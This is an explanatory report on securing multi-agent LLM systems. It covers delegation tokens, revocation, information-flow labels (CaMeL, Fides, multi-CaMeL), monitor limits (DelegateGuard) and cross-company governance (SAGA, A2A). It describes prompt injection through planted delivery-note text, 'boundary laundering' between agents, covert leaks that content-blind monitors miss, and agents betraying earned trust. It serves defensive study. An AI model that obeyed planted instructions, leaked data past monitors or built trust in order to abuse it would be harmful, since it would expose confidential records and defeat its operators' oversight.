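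The three frameworks met none of the requirements by default, which is consistent with Mellafe Zuvic's finding about LangGraph. None is presented as an authorisation system, so this is more a missing feature than a defect. MCP does better because it uses OAuth, but it has no rule that narrows authority when one agent delegates to another.

Dantuluri and Sundi also assessed which existing standards can meet each requirement. The SPIFFE standard, in the table below, gives running programs cryptographic identities. Mutual TLS and DPoP can each tie a token to its holder's secret key.

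| Requirement | Standards that meet it | Standards that partly meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person | token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | OpenID Connect, OAuth, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Only narrow authority when delegating | macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth, token exchange |
| Tie each token to its holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | macaroons, Biscuit, MCP |
| Keep tokens short-lived | OpenID Connect, OAuth, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | macaroons, Biscuit |
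| Replace keys automatically | SPIFFE | none |
| Revoke authority promptly | none | OpenID Connect, OAuth, SPIFFE, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | none | OpenID Connect, OAuth, token exchange, Biscuit, MCP |
| Decide outside the model | OAuth, macaroons, Biscuit | MCP |

No standard meets every requirement, so a company has to combine several. The entries in the comparisons are judgements, and those for MCP are inconsistent. The comparison of frameworks lists MCP as having partial revocation and key replacement but no logging, while the comparison of standards lists it as having logging but no revocation or key replacement.

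Real deployments may be less secure than the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools without authentication. Each of the 119 OAuth-enabled servers tested in the study had at least one authentication flaw.

### The broker's small reach

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, an enforcement point that every delegation and tool call must pass through. At each hand-over, it issues a new, short-lived token that covers only the sub-task and works only for the receiving agent. In 2,000 random scenarios, they measured how many actions a sub-agent could reach after an attacker took it over. The average was 1.5 with the broker, compared with all 8,100 actions in the environment when a single broad token was passed along unchanged.

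The environment is synthetic, and both numbers follow largely from its design. The broad token covers everything by definition, and 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks the researchers generated. The experiment confirms that the broker enforces the list it receives, but it doesn't show that anyone could write such a short list for a real task. Dantuluri and Sundi reasonably give the ratio less weight than the fact that the broker's limit doesn't grow with the environment. If the manufacturer adds a thousand records to its store, a helper that may read only note 512 can still read only that note.

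The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and withstood 11 attacks on its design. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so the scheme depends on how well the company protects those identities.

The paper reports that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks. But the broker can block only actions outside the sub-task, so a false note could still mislead an agent whose sub-task is reconciliation.

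Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product the paper presents as a real-world version of the same principles. The results come from a separate program of about 160 lines, so they don't measure how well the product works. The researchers haven't released that program, so nobody else can rerun the tests.

### Limits that several agents share

Narrowing each agent's authority doesn't necessarily limit what the agents can do together. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and gives each a token for one purchase. Neither token exceeds the original permission, but together the two agents can buy two items.

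AIP's spending limits have the same gap, because each limit applies to one token and the verifier doesn't add up spending. A research agent with a limit of $0.50 could give ten helpers limits of $0.50 each, for a total of $5.00. Prakash leaves enforcing the total to the surrounding software. Blast Radius Monotonicity doesn't prevent this either, since it compares each agent with its delegator and not with the other agents that received a share.

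The agents need a shared record of what remains. Before a purchase, the software checks the record and reserves the item in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both reserve the last one. If a purchase times out, the item must stay reserved until the shop confirms whether the order went through. The manufacturer would need the same kind of record for a rule such as "look up at most one competitor's price per task".

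An agent can narrow a macaroon or a Biscuit offline, but it can't check a shared limit without contacting whoever keeps the record.

### Taking authority back

The simplest way to revoke tokens is to let them expire quickly. AIP relies on tokens that last under an hour, and Birgisson and colleagues point out that macaroons take so little computation that they can last only seconds. A macaroon can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that the manager is still logged in. For faster revocation, a service can keep a list of tokens to refuse. The Biscuit library on Docs.rs gives each block its own identifier for this purpose. If the knowledge base refused the stock agent's block, it would also refuse every token that the stock agent had narrowed and passed on.

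That may remove too much if an agent has authority from more than one person. Suppose the purchasing manager and the warehouse manager have both authorised the stock agent to read delivery notes. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single link in the delegation graph, so that the stock agent keeps its access while another valid path remains. The effects of several simultaneous revocations must then be calculated together rather than added up, because the stock agent stays authorised if either manager's link is removed but not if both are.

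Companies also have to decide what happens when an agent gets its authority back. *ResidualAuth* (2026) distinguishes two rules. Under persistent-edge semantics, the permissions an agent has passed on are inactive while it is suspended and can become active again when it returns. Under cascading revocation, the system deletes them and someone has to grant them again. Cascading revocation seems safer after an attack, because the attacker may have created some of those permissions.

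Neither rule stops work that is already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and detects that the local program has exited. A remote worker can still act on a message that the task had already queued. In both MCP and the agent-to-agent protocol A2A, cancelling a task only requests that it stop.

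Zhu and Wang propose retiring the original grant and placing a barrier at each service that could still act on it. In a small test without real outside services, a scheduled operation still went through after cancellation alone and after retiring the grant alone, but not when the grant was retired and the barrier was in place. If a service can't confirm that it has stopped, their system reports the result as indeterminate and never treats a timeout as success.

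What revocation achieves therefore depends on how far the agent has got. If the manufacturer discovers the supplier's planted text and revokes the internal agent's access to prices, the possibilities are:

| Situation at that moment | Effect of revoking access | What else the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read the prices | Prevents the leak | Remove the planted text |
| The agent has read them or saved a copy | Blocks further reading, but the copy remains | Delete the copy and restrict where the agent can send data |
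| The email is waiting in a queue | None by itself | Ask the mail service to stop it |
| The mail service hasn't confirmed delivery | Can block another attempt | Ask the service what happened to the first one |
| The supplier has received the email | None | Nothing technical, since the supplier already has the prices |

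## Why can information leak when every permission is respected?

Suppose the purchasing manager asks the internal agent to review this week's bracket prices and deliveries, and then tell the supplier how its delivery went. The manager and the agent are both allowed to read prices, and the agent is allowed to email the supplier. If the agent mentions a competing supplier's price in the email, the supplier learns that price even though every permission check passes.

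Access checks control who may open a record, but not where its contents go afterwards. Banning sessions that combine price reads with outside messages would prevent this leak, but it would also block every harmless email to the supplier in those sessions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a yes-or-no gate and recommends adding information-flow control. With information-flow control, software labels data, copies the labels to anything derived from that data, and checks them before an agent acts on the data or sends it anywhere.

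### Labels for confidentiality and integrity

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records who may have influenced it. *SPA* (2026) traces these labels to two classic security models, Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity.

The labels combine in opposite ways when an agent mixes data, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Only people who may read both inputs may read the result, but anyone who influenced either input may have influenced the result:

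readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x + y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Here is what happens when a competitor's contract price and the supplier's delivery note enter the same summary:

| Data | Who may read it | Who may have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor's contract price | manufacturer, competitor | manufacturer |
| Supplier's delivery note | manufacturer, supplier | supplier |
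| Summary of both | manufacturer | manufacturer, supplier |

Software can then apply two rules before each tool call. The confidentiality rule is that every recipient of a message must be allowed to read its contents. The agent therefore can't send the summary to the supplier, who isn't allowed to read the price, or to the competitor, who isn't allowed to read the note. The integrity rule is that an important action, such as changing the approved-supplier list, must not depend on anything an untrusted party influenced, so the agent can't base such an action on the summary either.

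The confidentiality rule doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage. Text in a delivery note might still get the agent to delete a record, but not to disclose a price to someone who isn't allowed to see it. The rule would have stopped the ServiceNow attack if the software had counted everyone who could open the attacker's ticket as a recipient.

Labels have to last as long as the data. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for agents, stores each file's labels with the file, so they persist from one session to the next. If the internal agent saves a price in a general note on Monday, the note still has the price's label on Thursday. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose labelling each item in an agent's memory separately. If the whole memory had a single label, one saved price would stop the agent from sharing anything in that memory with suppliers.

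### How CaMeL separates planning from data

A model's input mixes everything the agent has read, so the simplest system gives the whole input one label and makes that label stricter after each read. This is safe but very restrictive. Once the agent has read a delivery note, for example, it can't take any important action for the rest of the task. When Costa and colleagues tried this on AgentDojo, the share of banking tasks GPT-4o completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

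CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in March 2025, avoids this by using two models. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data the tools return. It writes a short program, which might look like this for a request to summarise delivery notes:

```python
notes = read_notes(week="this week")
summary = isolated_model("Summarise these notes", notes)
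send_email(to="purchasing manager", body=summary)
```

The isolated model reads the notes but has no tools. A planted request for competitors' prices may distort the summary, but it can't add a line to the program to fetch them. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against the rules.

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems in which several agents each ran CaMeL. On their adapted version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. But on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the average task completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points.

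Most failures occurred because the planning model commits to a program before seeing any data, so it can't add a step when a result requires one. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without accounting for the difference.

CaMeL's separation also has gaps. If the program contains two branches, untrusted data can determine which one runs, and the interpreter can miss this indirect influence. Suppose a program sets an order to "normal" and changes it to "urgent" if a delivery note lists a shortage. If the note lists no shortage, the interpreter may treat "normal" as trusted, even though that value depended on the note.

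### How Fides tracks labels

Costa and colleagues, all at Microsoft, published Fides in May 2025. It keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the previous result, but hides some data from the model:

1. A tool returns a result, and the software compares the label of each field with the label of the model's current input.
2. If showing a field would make the input's label more restrictive, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
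3. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or ask an isolated model to process it. The answer goes into a new variable with the appropriate label.
4. If the model needs an answer to decide what to do next, it can ask for one in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and open only that.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the rules.

The fixed form limits how much an attacker can communicate. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice from n options at most log₂ n bits, whereas free text could contain instructions. Fides includes the form in the label, so a rule can allow a yes or no from an untrusted email but reject a paragraph from the same email.

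The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it. The averages give the four settings equal weight.

| Setting | No label checks | One label for the whole input | Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

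Fides did better than a single label but still completed about 41% fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the single label doubled to 16 points.

Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With the checks, none succeeded against either design, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. But they had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. The result therefore applies to correct labels, and a company that labels its own store will make mistakes.

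Fides also doesn't cover what people can infer from an agent's actions. If the internal agent orders from the competitor only when the competitor is cheaper, anyone who sees the order learns something about the price. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee that would rule this out, but concluded that it would forbid almost any visible action after an agent reads a secret.

### Why protected agents can fail together

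The 0.2% of attacks that got past CaMeL all worked like the one in the job-applicant test, where planted text reached the messaging agent inside another agent's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes part of the receiving agent's trusted instructions.

They also prove that protecting each agent individually isn't enough in general. The proof covers systems where agents form a hierarchy, at least two agents are present, and some tool returns untrusted data. It assumes that a user can ask an agent to call any of its tools and pass the result to any other. Consider the agent that calls the untrusted tool:

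- If it has an agent below it, some request will lead it to put the tool's result into that agent's instructions.
- If it has only an agent above it, it can return the result to that agent, which can then include it in a second request.

Either way, untrusted text ends up where the receiving agent expects instructions.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels. One carries instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other carries data, which the planning model can refer to by name but can't see:

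```python
# Ordinary request: the summary becomes part of the instructions
messenger("Send this to the warehouse: " + summary)

# Multi-CaMeL: the summary travels separately
messenger("Send the attached text to the warehouse.",
          variables={"text": summary})
```

The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output, so the sending model can't bypass the separation. The data also keeps its labels when it moves to the next agent.

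Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. These are the percentages that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second channel stopped the last nine or so attacks. On AssetOpsBench, it reduced task completion by only another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

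The experiments showed that planted text couldn't add actions to a plan, but they used no rules about who may receive which data, so they didn't test whether labels prevent disclosure. Peters-Gill and colleagues also leave agents that communicate through shared memory to future work. This is a significant gap for a knowledge base, where one agent's saved summary can become part of another agent's task weeks later. The same principle should still apply there, so storing and retrieving a text shouldn't make it more trusted.

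### What a monitor that ignores content can't stop

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, October 2026) combines data labels with authority that shrinks at each delegation. A grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the data labels it covers, the operations and destinations it allows, and how many more times agents may pass it on. A monitor outside the model checks every action against the grant and confirms that nobody has revoked an earlier grant in the chain.

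The paper's Proposition 1 identifies a leak that such a monitor can't prevent. It has three assumptions:

- The monitor decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but ignores the content and amount of data.
- A valid grant allows the agent to send data to some destination.
- Outsiders can see what arrives there.

The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor allows. If a secret replaces the message's text and everything the monitor checks stays the same, the monitor has to make the same decision, so it allows the secret and the outsiders read it.

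For example, if the internal agent is allowed to use a confidential drawing to tell the supplier whether a part fits, such a monitor can't distinguish "the part doesn't fit" from a full description of the drawing.

The proof replaces the text but keeps the labels unchanged, so it applies when the destination is allowed to receive the secret's label, or when agents declare the labels of their own messages. Labels can still prevent other leaks. If software has correctly labelled a competitor's price, and the supplier's mailbox isn't allowed to receive that label, the monitor will block the message.

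Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 26 attacks on five office workflows. Without a defence, 18 leaked data. Three defences each let three attacks through: DelegateGuard, a simple list of allowed destinations, and a basic form of label tracking. All three attacks posted details of an undisclosed software flaw in a public code-review comment, where the agent was supposed to write. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

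In ten other attacks, agents used revoked grants or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, and the list of destinations blocked none.

A company that uses such a monitor therefore needs further controls:

- **Content.** Something has to check what goes to each destination that outsiders can see, or a person has to approve it.
- **Amount.** Even one-word answers add up. If a competitor's price could be any of 1,024 values, the supplier can find it with ten questions of the form "is it below this?", because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.
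- **Labels.** The software that connects to each data source should attach them, because an agent under an attacker's control could leave them off. Data without a label shouldn't leave the company.
- **Destinations.** Someone should confirm each new outside address. In one test, adding a single unnecessary web address to the original grant let 30 of 45 attacks through.
- **Other routes.** The network has to block connections that bypass the monitor.

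### Private data in messages between agents

Checking only what leaves the company also misses what agents share with each other. For example, a medical scheduling agent might send another agent a patient's complete record, then return an appointment confirmation with no unnecessary details. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured such leaks in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, of which the task required three. They counted a leak whenever a sensitive field the task didn't require appeared in the final answer, in a message between agents or in shared memory.

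| Where private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent working alone | 43.2% |
| Final answer, several agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of these, several agents | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of multi-agent runs, information leaked inside the system but not in the final answer. These made up three in five of all the runs with a leak. Someone who checked only final answers would miss them and conclude that using several agents improves privacy.

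These leaks broke the principle of sharing only what a task needs, but the data didn't necessarily reach an outsider. They still matter because each extra copy is another that an attacker could reach with a planted instruction. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by now, so current leak rates may be lower.

In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) studied agents that represent different people, so a leak reaches another party. Three to seven agents negotiated over matters such as funding for a power line, and each held private facts that affected what it could accept. With no attacker involved, GPT-5 leaked 35.1% of its private facts when it had to infer what was private, and 25.0% when its instructions listed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 56.0% and 50.7% in the same two conditions.

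Most of these leaks were partial, such as an official hinting at a secret deadline by pressing for a quick deal. A filter that looks for the secret itself would miss the hint. Labels would catch it, but only by treating everything the agent writes after reading the deadline as secret. The agent then couldn't negotiate unless someone allowed it to release some of what it knows.

### Who may release labelled data

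Declassification is the authorised release of data that its label would otherwise hold back. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites earlier work that sorts release rules by what someone may release, who may release it, where and when. Suppose the manufacturer has two bracket suppliers and wants to use the competitor's lower price in its annual talks with the other one:

| Question | Release rule |
|---|---|
| What? | Whether the supplier's price is above or below the average, and nothing else |
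| Who? | The purchasing manager |
| Where? | The supplier's mailbox |
| When? | Once, during the annual price talks |

Releasing the average itself would be a mistake. If the supplier charges €2.40 and the average of the two prices is €2.25, the competitor must charge 2 × 2.25 − 2.40 = €2.10. The word "above" still reveals that the competitor is cheaper, but the manager chose to disclose that.

The integrity label also needs exceptions, and allowing one is called endorsement. For example, the internal agent has to act on delivery notes from the untrusted supplier. Once software has matched the quantity on a note with the warehouse count, the manufacturer could endorse that quantity and use it only to mark the note as reconciled.

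A model shouldn't make these exceptions by itself, since an attacker may have written what it reads. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model point out relevant evidence, but the model's explanation can't authorise a release. Limiting the model to a yes or no doesn't solve the problem. As Zhou and Zhang point out, the answer to "is this draft approved for external release?" carries very little information but can determine whether confidential data leaves the company. The release should depend on whether the source of the answer has the right to approve it.

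Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that an agent can't read its way out of a blocked release. Each new input can only remove permitted readers or lower the level of trust, so the label never loosens by itself. Their system offers other ways forward:

- An authorised person or program can approve one exact message. The approval leaves the labels unchanged and doesn't apply to any later message.
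- Approved software can produce a cleaned version, for example with the prices removed.
- The agent can read the sensitive or untrusted data in a separate branch, which returns only a short answer in a fixed form. The company still has to decide what label the answer gets.

These options greatly increased how much work the agent completed. On 20 simulated office workflows that the researchers wrote themselves, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks with all the options available. It completed 35% when they removed the system's suggestions for resolving a block, and 56.5% when they removed only the branches. No attack succeeded in any of the three setups, so removing the options did not measurably improve security.

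### When labels spread too far

The main objection to information-flow control is that labels accumulate, which researchers call label creep. If the internal agent reads one price, its next report inherits the price's label. Another agent that reads the report then passes the label on in its own output, and soon the rules allow very little to leave the company.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how far the arrangement of agents can reduce the spread of sensitive labels. They simulated thousands of tasks, without language models, and counted the tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran after an agent had received one. The simulation had no way to remove a label. It measured how labels spread, so it doesn't show how many real tasks would fail.

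Direct connections between agents helped most, because an intermediate agent picks up the label of any data that passes through it. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, sending everything through a central orchestrator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Spreading the work over more agents also helped, and so did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents.

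More connections are also harder to monitor. Linking every pair of n agents takes n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for 20. Linking only the agents that needed each other's data was as effective at keeping labels from spreading as linking every pair. Using fewer links also fits the earlier advice to limit which agents can influence one another.

Tracking can also be more selective. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which inputs influenced an answer and regenerates it from those inputs alone. If the price didn't influence the original answer, the new one doesn't need the price's label.

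Neither approach removes the need for release rules. Labels still spread in Gregory and colleagues' best arrangement because some steps depend on sensitive data. The manufacturer could keep delivery reports free of price labels by giving all its price tools to one agent and connecting that agent only to the purchasing agent. But any answer based on a price would still carry a price label, and someone would have to decide whether the supplier may see that answer.

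## How far should an agent trust one run by another organisation?

Labels and release rules limit what leaves the manufacturer's store, but once a record reaches the supplier's agent, the supplier decides what happens to it. If the manufacturer's own stock agent misbehaves, an administrator can read its instructions, search its logs and switch it off, but no one at the manufacturer can do this to the supplier's agent. The supplier can also change its agent's instructions or model without telling the manufacturer.

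Reid and colleagues add that each company's logs and monitoring cover only its own systems, so neither can reconstruct a joint failure alone. Reversing a mistake requires the other company's cooperation, a contract dispute or a court case.

A company's agents can end up dealing with another organisation's agent without the company knowing. For example, a manufacturer may have given an account to a clerk in a supplier's dispatch office. If the clerk starts using an agent to file the delivery notes, the login stays the same, but the manufacturer's agents are now dealing with an agent that the manufacturer doesn't govern.

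### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations accept common rules and use shared infrastructure. They may write the rules themselves or accept those of a platform.
- **Open environments:** no common rules bind everyone, although some participants may adopt shared standards voluntarily.

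The manufacturer's own agents fall under singular governance. Its dealings with the supplier can be federated, because the two have a contract. If the manufacturer publishes a call for bids and an unknown company's agent replies, that exchange is in an open environment. The table shows how the tiers apply to the manufacturer's store and who can use each control.

| Control | Singular | Federated | Open |
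|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what an agent may read and write in the store | manufacturer | manufacturer | manufacturer |
| Inspect the other agent's instructions and model | manufacturer | supplier, unless the contract requires disclosure | its owner |
| Stop the other agent | manufacturer | supplier (the manufacturer can only close its account) | its owner (the manufacturer can only refuse contact) |
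| Trace an error through both agents' logs | manufacturer | both companies, if they set up shared identities and logs | usually nobody |
| Test the agents together | manufacturer | both companies, in a shared test system | nobody (the manufacturer can test against stand-ins) |

Only the top row is the same in every column. The manufacturer's control over its own store doesn't depend on anyone else's cooperation, so the manufacturer should rely mainly on that control.

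To guard against confused deputies, the manufacturer can still check every privileged action against current authority, as Reid and colleagues advise, even though it can't see who at the supplier approved a request, or whether anyone did.

Mistakes about authority are more serious across a company boundary. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent spends several days negotiating with a seller's agent, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it agrees to a price above the new one. The buyer can't simply cancel, because the seller has a deal, and must use the marketplace's dispute process instead. Checking the limit again just before committing would have prevented this.

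### SAGA: deciding who may make contact

Federated governance needs infrastructure that both sides can use. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built one version around a central service, the Provider, which keeps a register of users and their agents. Here is how the supplier's agent would reach the internal agent:

1. **Registering people.** Someone at each company registers with the Provider, which verifies that person's identity through an outside service.
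2. **Registering agents.** Each person registers an agent and signs its network address and public keys. The Provider checks the signatures and adds its own. The manufacturer also uploads a batch of one-time public keys for the internal agent, which keeps the matching secret keys.
3. **Setting a contact policy.** The manufacturer lists which agents may contact the internal agent and how many one-time keys each may use. If several rules match, the most specific one applies. The manufacturer could allow the supplier's delivery agent ten keys and block all the supplier's other agents.
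4. **Making contact.** The supplier's agent asks the Provider for access. If the policy allows it and keys remain, the Provider sends the internal agent's address and a single key, and reduces the supplier's allowance by one.
5. **Issuing a token.** The two agents verify each other's certificates and compute a shared secret. The internal agent uses it to encrypt a token that contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the public key of the supplier's agent.
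6. **Checking later requests.** The supplier's agent attaches the token to each request. The internal agent checks that it issued the token to this agent, that the token hasn't expired and that some requests remain. The Provider isn't involved again until the token runs out.

The shared secret in the fifth step comes from a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Let x be the secret half of the one-time key and y the long-term secret of the supplier's agent. The public halves are gˣ and gʸ, modulo a large prime. Each side combines its own secret with the other's public half, and both get the same result:

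(gʸ)ˣ = (gˣ)ʸ

An eavesdropper who sees only the public halves can't feasibly compute it.

The manufacturer can also work out the most that the supplier's agent can ask. With b keys and Q requests per token, the limit is b × Q, so ten keys and 20 requests per token allow 200 requests before the manufacturer has to extend the allowance. A larger Q means fewer trips to the Provider. For m requests, the added time is

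(round trip to the Provider + computing time) × ⌈m/Q⌉

Raising Q, the number of requests each token allows, from 10 to 50 cuts the trips needed for 100 requests from ten to two. But if an attacker hijacks the supplier's agent, they can then make up to 50 hostile requests with each token instead of ten.

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight kinds of hostile agent. It stopped seven, including agents that presented an expired token, used a token issued to another agent or tried to register copies of themselves. The eighth had a valid token and could communicate until the token expired. In three ordinary tasks, such as arranging a meeting, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to jobs that took between 28 and 365 seconds. The attack tests mostly confirm that SAGA enforces its own rules, but the timings show that such checks add little delay.

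The attack with a valid token matters most here, because the supplier's agent would have one. SAGA limits how often that agent can make requests but doesn't check what it requests, and one request is enough to read a competitor's price. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to make contact is separate from authorisation of later requests. The manufacturer therefore still needs an enforcement point at the store.

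Blocking an agent in the contact policy stops it from getting new keys. But the internal agent doesn't check that policy on later requests, so it should also discard any token it has already issued to the blocked agent.

SAGA also requires both companies to trust whoever runs the Provider, and no protocol yet connects several Providers. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a compromised Provider could admit users without verifying them, hand out extra keys, or ignore an order to deactivate an agent.

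The strongest fix is to run the Provider on several machines and require a quorum of honest ones to agree on each operation, but this cut throughput to about 1% of the original on the most common requests. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of throughput, and having agents' owners send test requests kept about 85%, but both methods detect cheating only after it starts. For two companies that exchange a few hundred notes a week, even the quorum method might be fast enough.

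### What Agent2Agent leaves to the companies

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different vendors find each other and hand over tasks. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version came out in March 2026. By August, more than 150 organisations backed it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and companies were using it in supply chains and financial services. AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, examines version 1.0.1, released in May, in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026).

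Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do, how to reach it and how callers must authenticate. The publisher can sign the card. To verify the signature, software converts the card's contents to a standard format, following rules that the Agentic AI Foundation describes, and checks the signature against the publisher's public key. A valid signature shows that the card came from the domain it names, but not that the agent behaves as the card describes.

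| Question | What A2A provides | What the companies must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who published this agent? | An optional signature on the card | Whether to trust the publisher |
| Who is calling? | Authentication of requests | How the caller gets its credentials |
| May the caller see this task? | A required check on every operation | The rules that the check applies |
| What if a step needs more authority? | A way to pause the task and ask | Who may approve, what the approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it |
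| Which operation does the caller want? | Free text in the message | How to name the operation so that software can check it |

An early version of the A2A specification already required servers to authenticate every request and left the process of getting credentials outside the protocol.

Pausing a task is useful only if the companies agree on whose approval counts. Suppose the supplier's agent asks the internal agent for a drawing, and the internal agent pauses because the request exceeds its authority. A2A leaves the caller, here the supplier's agent, to obtain the authorisation. A manager at the supplier might approve the request, but the drawing belongs to the manufacturer. The current draft of the specification warns agents not to treat the pause as authorisation or assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task.

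The lack of a named operation is a bigger problem for an enforcement point. An MCP request names the tool, so software can look up whether the caller may use it. An A2A message has no field that names the operation, so the receiving agent has to infer from the text what the caller wants.

AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation it wants to perform. The declaration could only narrow what the caller may do. If the supplier's agent declared "delivery status" and then asked for prices, the internal agent would refuse. Declaring "read prices" would not give the supplier's agent the right to read them. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension. AGNTCY's own software can't yet issue an approval tied to a single task.

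### Standards for identity between companies

Before the supplier's agent can get a delegation token, the manufacturer's authorisation server has to recognise the software requesting it. Usually, someone registers each agent with each partner and exchanges a secret. A supplier with five agents and 20 customers would need 100 registrations. Letting software register itself was once the preferred method in MCP, but South warned that open registration creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

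The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on an alternative called Client ID Metadata Documents. The agent's software identifies itself with a web address, where its company publishes a description and public keys. The manufacturer's server fetches these and uses them to verify the software, so the supplier doesn't have to register in advance or share a secret. The July 2026 version of MCP already recommends this method when the parties have no prior registration.

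It was still a draft in August 2026, as were two related IETF proposals that AGNTCY describes. One, Transaction Tokens, carries an unchangeable record of a chain of calls, but only within one organisation's systems or another shared trust domain. The other covers sharing authorisation information between domains, which is closer to what the manufacturer and supplier need. Until companies agree on common standards, they may have to rely on vendors' own identity systems. South warns that each system would need separate integration work and bring its own vulnerabilities.

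### The dispute over earned trust

Identity standards can show which company runs an agent, but not whether the agent is reliable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would make access depend on continuing measures of trust and cut it off when those measures fall. This has advantages over fixed permissions, which can't adjust when an agent's performance changes and treat a careful supplier the same as a careless one.

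Reid and colleagues are more sceptical, especially about open environments, where they consider evidence from past behaviour easy to manipulate. They warn of "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust and then abuses it when the stakes are highest. A good record deters this only while it is worth more to the agent than the betrayal. Suppose the supplier earns €30,000 a year from its contract, and knowing its competitors' prices would help it win another contract worth €200,000. The supplier might then reasonably spend two years submitting perfect delivery notes to build trust, and its trust score would be highest when it asked for the prices.

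A bad record also matters little if the agent can get a new identity. One owner can create many identities that vouch for each other. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 90 each. This risk is smaller with the supplier, which has a registered company name and a contract, than with an unknown bidder.

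An honest supplier might also be running a hijacked agent, and the agent's good record would only cover its behaviour before the attack. If the agent's trust score depends on other agents' reports, a rival could file false complaints to get the supplier cut off.

Trust measures still have some use despite these objections. Reid and colleagues include reputation systems among the controls for federated governance, as long as identities persist. Tomašev and colleagues themselves point out that tasks with easily checked results need less trust, while irreversible tasks need stricter controls. A sensible rule for the manufacturer would be to let the supplier's past performance affect how closely it checks the supplier's work, but never which confidential records the supplier may see.

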